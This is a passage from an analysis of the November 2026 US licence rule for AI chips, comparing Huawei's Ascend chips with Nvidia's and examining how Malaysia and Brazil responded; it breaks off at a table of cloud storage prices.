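Chinese companies want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for 950DT production in 2026. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60% and told customers that components were scarce.

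Other Chinese suppliers are also concentrating on their home market. In August 2026, Alibaba began renting out a large system built on its own chips, but only to domestic users, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*.

The November 2026 rule will probably leave even fewer chips for export, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia will want more Chinese ones at home. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule would hurt Chinese AI in the short term but speed up the development of alternatives, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The rule also gives Malaysian and Brazilian companies a reason to look for Chinese chips, but Chinese companies may buy them first.

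If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output anyway, those chips would be equivalent to 88,000 H100s. Split evenly among only the five countries in the November rule, that would be about 17,600 each. The AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap was 50,000 per country over three years. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington authorised for G42 and Humain in 2025 are equivalent to about 15% of Huawei's total 2026 output.

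A small government project is much easier to supply. An order for 3,000 chips would take 0.2% of Huawei's annual output, and Beijing backs a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, so Huawei might fill such an order even while customers in China were waiting. Malaysia has been evaluating the 910C for such a project (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*), and Huawei has explored sales in Egypt. A few of these contracts would show that Huawei can win politically important customers, but not that it could replace Nvidia as the main supplier to a country's data centres.

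### How Ascend chips compare with Nvidia's

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 8,000, roughly half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The 910C figure below is calculated backward from Epoch AI's production totals.

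| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB per second |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB per second |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | up to 144 GB | 4 TB per second |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB per second |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB per second |

The newer 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C. Huawei used smaller dies for it, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The B300 has almost seven times the 950's TPP, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will release two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first and third quarters of 2027. Huawei has said each generation will double the computing power of the last.

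TPP understates how useful the 950DT is for running trained models. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip generally has to read the required weights from memory. If those weights fill 80 gigabytes, the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second, can generate at most 4,000 ÷ 80 = 50 tokens a second for a single user. The limit would be 100 for a B300 and 20 for a 950PR. Huawei designed the 950PR for the earlier step of processing the user's prompt, which needs more calculation and less memory bandwidth.

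Price matters as much as speed, but there is no authoritative price for the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. If Huawei's 60% price increase is added to the $20,000, the B300 is better value on both measures. However, the reported revenue forecast of $12 billion from 1.5 million chips suggests a lower price for the 950DT. It works out to an average of $8,000 per chip, although that average includes cheaper models.

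In the earlier example of a company in São Paulo, a Chinese cluster cost 70% as much as an American one and performed 70% as well. Those figures are realistic at Epoch AI's prices if memory bandwidth limits the company's work. If computing power limits it, as is usual in training, the $70 million Chinese cluster would do only about 21% of the work of the $100 million American one. It would earn about $50 million over 48 months, less than it cost, so it would not be worth buying however long the American licence was delayed.

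Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said only such large clusters could overcome the limits of Chinese chip manufacturing, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a newer Huawei system will connect up to 8,192.

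The extra chips and optical links use a lot of electricity. By industry estimates from 2025, the CloudMatrix 384 drew about four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack but had less than twice the computing capacity, so each calculation took more than twice as much electricity. That is tolerable in Inner Mongolia, where power is cheap, but would be harder to justify in a country where electricity is expensive or unreliable.

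### What leaving CUDA involves

Most AI developers write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes the work to small programs called kernels that run on the chip. Nvidia's kernels depend on CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, was first released in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

A company that only wants to run a popular open model may find it fairly easy to switch to Huawei's chips. Huawei has been connecting them to PyTorch and to vLLM, a widely used program for running models, so the buyer can install Huawei's version of the software and check that the answers are as good and arrive as quickly as before. DeepSeek has already adapted a model to Huawei's Ascend chips, and foreign customers who buy them to run DeepSeek can build on that work.

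A company with its own kernels has to rewrite them for the new chip, test that they give the same results and tune them. Poor tuning can make them run much slower. In tests that Epoch AI cites, one program for running models produced almost five times as many tokens as another, even on identical Nvidia hardware. Huawei has tried to reduce this work by making the 950 support CUDA's style of programming. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* credits the similarity with helping attract buyers in China.

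Training a large model is harder still, because thousands of chips have to exchange data for weeks without a serious failure. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones to run the finished models. A foreign company without Huawei's engineers on site is unlikely to do better.

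Most banks and ministries want to run an existing model, and perhaps adapt it to local documents, rather than train a large one from scratch. Ascend chips are best suited to running and adapting models. The difficulty of leaving CUDA is therefore a strong reason for AI developers to stay with Nvidia but a weaker one for governments pursuing sovereign AI.

### What Huawei Cloud offers abroad

Renting Ascend chips avoids the cost of buying them and much of the work of running them. Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after its launch in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days, recover from a failure within 10 minutes, and deliver 20% more tokens than the company's previous generation of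 equipment. The R2 episode is a reason to wait for customers to confirm these figures.

TechNode gives no prices, names no customers and does not say where the chips are. "Available to overseas customers" could mean chips in Johannesburg or chips in China that a customer in Johannesburg can rent. As recently as June 2026, Huawei was still only considering whether to deploy Ascend chips in Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The launch is therefore evidence that Huawei wants foreign customers, but not that it has installed many chips abroad.

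Huawei has an overseas network through which it could offer its Ascend AI chips. Its cloud business has regions, or groups of nearby data centres, in countries including Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It also trains local partners' executives, sales staff and engineers, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei Cloud Review and Global Sales Partner Policies for 2026*. But most cloud customers use ordinary processors for websites, databases and storage, so a Huawei region may not contain any Ascend chips.

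Huawei's American competitors are far larger. In Gartner's figures for 2023, Huawei had about 4% of worldwide revenue from rented computing infrastructure, compared with 39% for Amazon and 23% for Microsoft. Most of Huawei's revenue came from China. These figures predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres. Since then, the American companies have had access to Nvidia's best chips, and the November 2026 rule exempts them.

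### The American warning against Ascend chips

A country that turns to Huawei to avoid American export rules may still be subject to them. When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, it also advised that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been designed or made in violation of American export controls, and that companies using them risked enforcement action (BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025)).

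The legal argument is that if Huawei or its manufacturer needed an American licence under the foreign direct product rule and did not have one, the chip is already the product of a violation. General Prohibition 10 then bars others from knowingly dealing in it. The ban covers buying, using, financing, ordering, storing, transporting and servicing such goods, according to Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025). A bank that finances an Ascend data centre could therefore be at risk along with the owner.

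BIS's guidance covers Chinese-designed chips that meet the thresholds of export control number 3A090. It names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes that list as non-exhaustive. The Ascend 950 came out later, but its total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000 is well above the 4,800 at which the strictest category begins.

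The Commerce Department's first public statement was blunter than the guidance, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. The department then changed the statement to describe the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascends, according to The Japan Times. Beijing complained that the warning undermined trade talks the two governments had just held in Geneva. After the change, China's commerce ministry said the restrictions were the same in substance, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). That is largely right, since the guidance still presumes a violation. The softer wording leaves a buyer more room to argue that its particular chips were made legally, though few buyers could prove it.

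Chinese companies have installed hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips despite the warning. Many of these companies already face American restrictions and have Beijing's support. A Malaysian bank or Brazilian telecoms company has more to lose, because it probably relies on American software, chips and dollar payments. It is uncertain how far BIS would go against such a buyer, but the company's lawyers may advise against taking the risk. A ministry that does little business with American companies has less to fear, although its contractors and lenders may still be vulnerable.

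This pressure discourages the switch that the exclusion view predicts. A Malaysian data-centre owner now needs permission to buy Nvidia chips and risks penalties if it buys Huawei's instead, so it may build nothing or rent from an American company.

### Selling computing power from inside China

Chinese companies can avoid some of these obstacles by running the chips in China and selling the output abroad. People's Daily Online's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026), a state media article, describes AI tokens from servers in China as a new kind of export. DeepSeek's paid service already works this way for many foreign users.

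In November 2026 Huawei and several partners opened a data centre for foreign customers in Shantou, on China's southern coast. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the site uses 950DT chips and sits beside a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Customers send their data there for processing and receive the results. The distance matters little for most uses, because a signal takes well under a tenth of a second to travel to Jakarta and back.

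The Shantou site is small, having cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Even if its owners had spent the whole sum on 950DTs at $20,000 each, it would hold 7,500 of them, equivalent to fewer than 4,000 H100s, and they also had to pay for the building, cooling and networks. Serving foreign customers from China also does not increase the supply of chips, so each one used at Shantou leaves one fewer for Chinese companies.

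Remote service works for a shop in Bangkok that wants a chatbot or a tool to sort customer emails. Demand for such tools is growing in Southeast Asia. A survey of 330 companies there found that nearly half had moved beyond trials of AI, according to an article on a Chinese state news site (富博, 2026, *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?*). However, these customers can also buy tokens from American companies.

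Remote service from Shantou is less useful to the buyers that the November 2026 rule affects most. A Malaysian developer needs chips in its own building because it makes its money by renting them out. Remote service also doesn't help banks and ministries that must keep their data in their own country. Huawei would still have to export chips to supply these buyers.

A customer that uses Ascend chips remotely faces less risk of American penalties because it never owns or imports them, although the ban on "use" might still apply. Its purchases are also harder to measure. A company in Jakarta that sends requests to DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would be using Ascend chips, perhaps without knowing it, and the chips would not appear in Indonesia's import statistics.

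## Malaysia's response

Harithas expected the 2025 caps to hurt Malaysia more than any other country. The caps never took effect, but plans for a national AI system built on Huawei's Ascend chips surfaced in Malaysia in May 2025 and again in September 2026. Both times, Malaysian companies could still import Nvidia chips without a licence.

### American chips and Chinese customers

*Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia had approved 117 data centres by November 2026, and that 55 of them were operating. At full load, all 117 would need about 23,500 megawatts. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) across 86 projects. Approval doesn't guarantee that a company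 will build, but Malaysia's government has good reason to protect an industry that makes up a third of the investment it approved.

Lenders and tenants were still expanding in Malaysia a month before the November rule. On 13 October, news broke that seven banks had lent the Singapore-based developer DayOne another 15 billion ringgit for data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, doubling its financing there (Hsiao 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*). Aolani, a Singaporean AI cloud company, signed letters of intent for 500 megawatts of Malaysian capacity from the second half of 2027 (Tanner, *Aolani commits to 500MW of AI data centre capacity in Malaysia*).

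The money comes from both American and Chinese investors. Across all industries, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the approvals in those nine months, and Chinese and Singaporean investors for about 38 billion each. Google has a $15 billion project in the country. Tencent has been preparing to open its first Malaysian cloud region, according to Tanner's *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia*.

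But an investor's nationality is a poor guide to who uses the chips. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the YTL group. A Wall Street Journal investigation, as summarised by the technology writer Michael Parekh, found that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies.

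Malaysia's data-centre industry depends on China mostly for customers, and on the United States for both chips and customers. A Johor operator that rents Nvidia servers to Alibaba has little use for Huawei's Ascend chips. It does well when Washington lets it buy American hardware and rent it to Chinese companies.

### The announcement of May 2025

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule put Malaysia in the middle of three tiers of access to American AI chips. On 13 May, the Trump administration dropped the rule and warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

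Six days later, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to run Ascend servers "at national scale". In her prepared remarks, she promised 3,000 units by 2026 and a model from DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025). The plan combined Chinese chips with a Chinese model, which is close to what critics of the 2025 rule had predicted.

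David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, interpreted it that way. "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here," he wrote, adding that the administration was rescinding the Biden-era curbs "just in time" (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he cited the speech to justify repealing the rule.

Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei the next day and gave no reason. Huawei said that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had bought none (Taipei Times, 2025). Malaysia's trade ministry called the project a private initiative but insisted on the country's right to act in its own interest.

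The size of the plan counts against Sacks's explanation, because the caps in the abandoned rule would not have stopped Malaysia from building a system this large with American chips. Teo did not specify which Ascend chip she meant, but if the 3,000 units were single 910C chips, they would equal about 2,400 H100s, or less than 5% of Malaysia's basic allowance under the rule. A single buyer could have imported most of those 2,400 in one year under the exemption for small orders. Planning probably began while the caps were still pending, so resentment at Malaysia's middle-tier ranking could have contributed, but neither Teo nor the trade ministry has said so on the record.

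The retraction is better evidence of American influence. Washington had just threatened penalties for using Ascend chips, and a senior White House adviser had publicly singled out Malaysia. Malaysia's government reversed its position within a day, before anyone had bought a chip.

### A permit for chips leaving the country

The permit Malaysia introduced in July 2025 applied only to American AI chips leaving the country or passing through it. A chip that stayed in Johor did not need one, even if engineers in Hangzhou used it remotely.

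Trade figures suggest that the permit did not stop physical diversion either. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared Chinese and Taiwanese customs data. China recorded server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan recorded. Part of the gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan through Malaysia to China therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures.

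To judge whether these were AI servers, they divided the value of the trade through Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units. The average was between $350,000 and $450,000, which they consider far too high for ordinary servers. It rose sharply in 2026, after Malaysia introduced its permit.

The method is limited because the customs category includes ordinary servers and two countries' trade figures often don't match. Nanos and his colleagues also think the largest flow of re-exported chips goes through the United States itself, so Malaysia may not be the main route. Still, their figures help explain why BIS listed Malaysia even though it had already tightened its own rules.

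### The sovereign AI project

American policy gave Malaysian officials more to worry about in 2026. In March, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that BIS was considering basing chip licences on how much computing power a buyer wanted. BIS withdrew the proposal before issuing it, according to Fudan University. On 31 May, BIS guidance confirmed that overseas units of Chinese companies needed licences, but let data centres keep using and servicing chips they had already installed. In its discussion of Southeast Asian supply chains, investingLive (2026) singled out Malaysia.

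On 7 September Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) sovereign AI project. The project is meant to give the country more control over national data, according to the Bloomberg text in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). If the deal goes ahead, Malaysia will be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

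The government had held a public tender and selected Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, to run the infrastructure. Kannan (2026), in *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*, notes that the company already uses Huawei equipment in its cloud network and Nvidia chips in its AI computing service. Inexperience with Nvidia was therefore not why it was considering Huawei.

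Malaysia was considering the Ascend 910C, which BIS had named in its 2025 warning, rather than the newer 950. Stan reported that the 950 was still in limited production at the time. Bloomberg's sources did not know how many chips Malaysia would buy. Half the budget would buy about 12,000 chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. That is roughly 3% of Epoch AI's estimate for 910C production in 2026, so Huawei could probably fill the order. A long delay might make the order harder to fill, because the 910C uses foreign memory that Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

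Wang reported that no supplier decision had been announced as of 8 September, and none appears to have been announced by early December. Officials from Malaysia's National Security Council were due to visit Washington later in September, and the government was considering another tender that would let Nvidia and AMD compete. The United States was preparing hardware and financing packages for developing countries.

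The whole project is worth 1.6% of the data-centre and cloud investment that Malaysia approved in nine months. Choosing Huawei would be a political success for China, but most of Malaysia's AI computing would still run on American chips.

### Why Malaysia considered Huawei

The main reason given in press accounts is control over sensitive data, as the project would keep government, military and intelligence data inside Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has objected to the US Cloud Act, which lets American courts order American technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. He called the law unreasonable, then asked, "how does one argue with President Trump?" (SAYS's *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips*).

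The Cloud Act is a good reason for Malaysia to avoid storing secret files with Microsoft or Amazon, but a weaker reason to avoid Nvidia. Telekom Malaysia could own Nvidia chips and install them in its own building, so that no American cloud company would hold the data. The Act therefore explains why Malaysia wanted its own data centre better than it explains why Huawei should supply the chips.

Price may explain more of that choice. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) pointed to Huawei's steep discounts during a worldwide shortage of memory chips. Huawei has raised the price of its newer 950DT in China, but it might still offer a foreign government cheaper 910Cs to win a prominent customer. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cited someone familiar with discussions in Anwar's administration, who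 said the government considered any decision purely commercial, though officials who want to avoid a quarrel with Washington would probably say that anyway. Telekom Malaysia's existing Huawei equipment would also have made the purchase easier, as the price-and-access view predicts.

Malaysia did not come under the licence requirement until ten weeks after Bloomberg's report, but the press had been warning of American controls for 14 months. A ministry planning a system that had to last for years could reasonably have wanted chips whose supply and support did not depend on American approval.

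That explanation has two problems. None of the published accounts mentions fear of a future licence requirement as a motive. A buyer who expects such a requirement also has a reason to order Nvidia chips before it starts, which Telekom Malaysia was free to do. The October loan to DayOne suggests that banks with billions of ringgit at risk did not expect the rule to disrupt the industry soon.

Malaysia may also have been bargaining for better terms on Nvidia chips. It was considering Huawei's hardware while a delegation prepared to visit Washington and officials discussed a new tender for American companies. Any such bargaining did not keep Malaysia off the November list.

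On this evidence, data control and price explain the interest in Huawei better than chip restrictions do. Expected restrictions may have added to it, and the government's internal papers might show that they mattered more than press accounts suggest. The interest in Huawei could also have influenced American policy, since officials deciding which countries need licences may trust a government less if it is considering Huawei chips. BIS, however, gave diversion as the reason for its policy.

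### Complying with the November rule

On 18 November, two days after the United States announced the licence requirement, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres must comply with the American rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Johari was in Shenzhen, the Chinese city where Huawei has its headquarters. He also wanted Washington to clarify the requirement and its effect on services that data centres provide to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

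A second American measure soon affected Malaysia. By 24 November, BIS had added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were involved in diverting advanced chips. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed had passed Nvidia chips to China. BIS listed three of the seven under Malaysia, but the trade ministry replied that only two, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, were Malaysian. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary, and Malaysian records did not show it operating or renting a data centre in the country.

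The Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which approves and promotes investment, said it would advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. No new law required this, but the ministry promised action against anyone who had broken existing laws. If the government had wanted to resist American controls, it could have left the decision to each operator.

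Within days, DayOne told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts from it in Malaysia, according to *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (Coglianese, 2026). *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (The Business Times, 2026) adds that the termination would take up to 90 days, and that DayOne needed the break to persuade investors to reconsider its prospects. DayOne's billings had passed one gigawatt in October, so Speedmatrix accounted for less than 2% of its business by power capacity, and losing that rent would hurt DayOne much less than losing the confidence of its banks.

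Banks can enforce American policy faster than licence officers can. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, banks had put loans on hold for some projects with Chinese tenants, and some operators were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The head of a Malaysian property consultancy told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expected funding problems for projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with the rules.

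### What the rule has cost so far

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure is not specific to Malaysia, and it combines cancelled contracts with delayed ones, which may go ahead if BIS grants licences. Nanos and colleagues used public trade statistics to estimate the value of the affected server trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The two amounts measure different things and may overlap, so they should not be added together.

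A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously, gave Mustaffa a bleaker forecast. He thought up to half of the future capacity that companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. Operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance to fix the price, he said, and half of the resulting capacity was intended for Chinese clients. His forecast depends on how many Chinese tenants leave and whether others replace them.

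The losses will probably be uneven. Some Malaysian data centres host shopping sites and social media for Chinese companies, and the rule on remote access largely does not affect this work. Others rent out Nvidia clusters for training models, which Washington wants to stop. Servers already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI, so the shortage of new chips may become more obvious in the new year.

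An operator that loses its Chinese tenants has little reason to replace its Nvidia chips with Ascends. The Nvidia chips still work, and the obvious replacement tenants are American cloud companies, which do not need a licence to bring in more. So far the rule has pushed Malaysian operators away from Chinese customers without moving them to Chinese suppliers. That fits the leverage view better than the exclusion view, although two and a half weeks is a short time to judge by.

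### Anwar's limits

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Anwar told parliament he was willing to let Washington require that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. But he would not agree to stop companies from China or anywhere else from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila, and had also told the US Secretary of State and the US Trade Representative.

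The November BIS rule covers advanced chips shipped into Malaysia, mainly for data centres, but Anwar was describing a restriction on chips that factories in Malaysia export. He may have been referring to a condition in wider trade talks, since Malaysia has a large electronics industry and he said the terms were subject to existing agreements. He may also have confused the two subjects while answering questions. Either way, his statement does not show whether Malaysia has accepted the limits on renting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

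He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries, and he named Nvidia and Google among the American companies it needed. He compared the American condition to a Saudi oil investor requiring that oil produced in Malaysia go to Saudi Arabia for processing, but he did not threaten to buy from Huawei. A non-aligned government might be expected to respond this way, accepting conditions on American investment but refusing to extend them to Chinese investment.

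The sovereign AI project could still strain that position. In September, Telekom Malaysia could have bought Nvidia chips without Washington's permission, but the chips now need a licence, and Nvidia has halted server shipments to the country. Renting from an exempt American cloud company would avoid the wait but bring back the Cloud Act problem. If the government holds another tender and the American bidders cannot promise a delivery date, the licence requirement could help Huawei win, although Malaysia was already leaning toward Huawei before the requirement existed.

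## Brazil's response

In Brazil the November 2026 rule affected plans, including the government's own, while in Malaysia it mostly affected companies that were already renting out Nvidia chips. Three months earlier, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had divided new public money for AI computing between a project with Chinese partners and a supercomputer that officials expected Nvidia to supply.

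### Reactions to the two rules

Brazil's middle-tier ranking in January 2025 seems to have had little effect on its politics. No protest by the Lula government stands out in the four months before Washington abandoned the caps. The newspaper Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) mentions the ranking briefly, as background to a story about Chinese cloud companies.

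The licence requirement got more attention. On 16 November 2026, Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) quoted the US Commerce Department's explanation that remote computing in third countries must not undermine existing restrictions. A day later, Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that the Brazilian government was assessing the impact. Malaysia's trade minister had told data centres to comply within two days of the announcement. Brazil's government appears to have announced neither compliance measures nor retaliation by early December.

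The most detailed Brazilian criticism came from the technology news site Capital Digital. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, pointed out that BIS had named no Brazilian company and given no evidence of diversion specific to Brazil. He called the listing preventive.

### The advantage for American-owned data centres

Queiroz mainly objects to the exemption for American companies. If a Brazilian company and an American one built identical data centres in Fortaleza, only the Brazilian company would need a licence for its chips. Brazilian projects now depend on a decision in Washington that their American competitors can avoid, though Queiroz does not think this makes the projects unviable.

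A Brazilian developer could get around the problem by leasing its building to an American cloud company or selling itself to an American parent. Either option would keep American chips in Brazil but give American companies more of the business, which would deepen the grievance without helping Huawei.

Neither works for a ministry that wants its own computers. Queiroz also notes that a data centre in Brazil may have to follow American limits on whom it serves, which weakens the case for a "sovereign" cloud built on American chips. If the unequal treatment pushes anyone in Brazil toward Chinese hardware, public bodies will probably be the first to move.

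### The national supercomputer

The government plans to install a supercomputer in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-east, where companies, universities and public bodies will be able to train and run AI models. The National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) will run the project. Science minister Luciana Santos said that 60% of Brazil's AI processing takes place abroad and that the new machine would reduce this dependence (Vilela, 2026, *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*).

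The target is 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 quintillion calculations a second. The number of chips this requires depends on the precision of the calculations, which the announcement did not specify. An H100 performs almost 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so the machine would need about 7,300 of them, or half as many if the target refers to 8-bit calculations. Newer chips would reduce the number. The larger figure is about 15% of the 50,000 H100s that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed Brazil, so the project would have fit under that cap.

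Officials expected Nvidia to win the tender, according to China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Folha names Google as another possible supplier of the main components. Since November, chips above the American thresholds from either company have needed a licence because the buyer is a Brazilian institution, and the rule has no exception for public research.

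But the rule did not cause the project's current delay. *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the foundation running the tender had already moved the opening of bids from 8 October to 4 November. On 29 October, 18 days before the American announcement, the foundation suspended the tender to sort out the technical specifications. Bidders will have 35 working days once it publishes a new version, so the choice of supplier will probably slip into 2027, according to *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026).

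The rule could still influence who wins. The tender allows up to 520 days for delivery but awards points for delivering within 360. A supplier that waits several months for a licence could meet the 520-day limit but lose those points. A Chinese supplier would not have that problem, though it would have to persuade Brazilian officials to ignore the American warning against Ascend chips.

Price will count for less than originally planned. The tender first gave 70% of the score to technical quality and 30% to price, but the foundation then cut price's share to 10% and gave the other 20% to production in Brazil. Suppose a Chinese bidder charges 30% less than an American one and therefore leads it by 30% of the points available for price. That lead would have been nine points out of 100 under the original terms and is three under the new ones. Points for local production depend on where a company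 manufactures the servers, so an American supplier can earn them too.

The tender also bars consortia, so each group that Washington designated under its AI Exports Program on 16 November would have to put forward a single member to supply everything, from chips to training for Brazilian staff.

The tender is an unusually clear test of the exclusion view because officials expected an American supplier before the rule, and the foundation still has to publish the final terms. If the government now rewrites the terms to avoid American licences, or chooses Huawei because Nvidia cannot promise a delivery date, the licence requirement will be the most likely cause of the change.

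### Redata and the data centre in Ceará

Redata is a Brazilian programme of tax incentives meant to attract investors and make data centres cheaper to build. It does not require any particular chip, but any project not owned by an American company is now subject to the licence requirement if it orders the most powerful American chips. Queiroz worries that Brazilian investors could receive the tax break and still be at a disadvantage against American rivals.

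A tax break does little to make up for a long wait. In the earlier São Paulo example, tax relief of 10% would make the American cluster $10 million cheaper and the Chinese one $7 million cheaper. The longest acceptable wait for the American chips would rise only from 8.4 to 9 months.

The third project is the data centre for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, at the port of Pecém in the north-eastern state of Ceará. In *Data center no Brasil*, a newspaper column from the day the rule took effect, Souza uses the data centre to illustrate why Washington wants to know who uses chips in Brazil. He argues that the rule targets the computing power Brazil hopes to sell abroad.

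It is unclear which chips the site will use, and the effect of the rule depends on who buys them. If ByteDance buys the chips itself, Brazil's listing adds little, because the 2023 rules on Chinese-owned companies already covered it. If a Brazilian company buys the chips and rents them to ByteDance, it now needs a licence, and the remote-access limit may also apply.

The exception for social media recommendations may keep much of TikTok's computing outside that limit, but it would not cover training a large language model at Pecém.

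ByteDance could also ship Chinese chips to Ceará. It already buys Huawei's Ascend 950PR in China, according to Patrick. If it sent some to Brazil, trade statistics would show Chinese AI chips arriving after an American restriction, even though no Brazilian buyer had changed supplier.

### Chinese cloud companies and their prices

Chinese cloud companies were growing in Brazil well before the licence requirement. Huawei Cloud reported in October 2026 that its Brazilian business had grown 205% in three years, and Tencent reported 300% over the same period. Neither company publishes its market share, so Tencent's growth may have started from a small base. Alibaba entered the market in August with AI-focused data centres, part of a $53 billion worldwide plan, according to Erlich's *Gigante chinesa Alibaba instala data centers no Brasil com foco em IA* (2026).

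Brazilian buyers needed no licence for American chips in any of those three years, and the threat of caps lasted only four months. Folha explains the growth by lower prices and government contracts, and gives these prices for storage:

| Provider | Price per terabyte |
|---|---|
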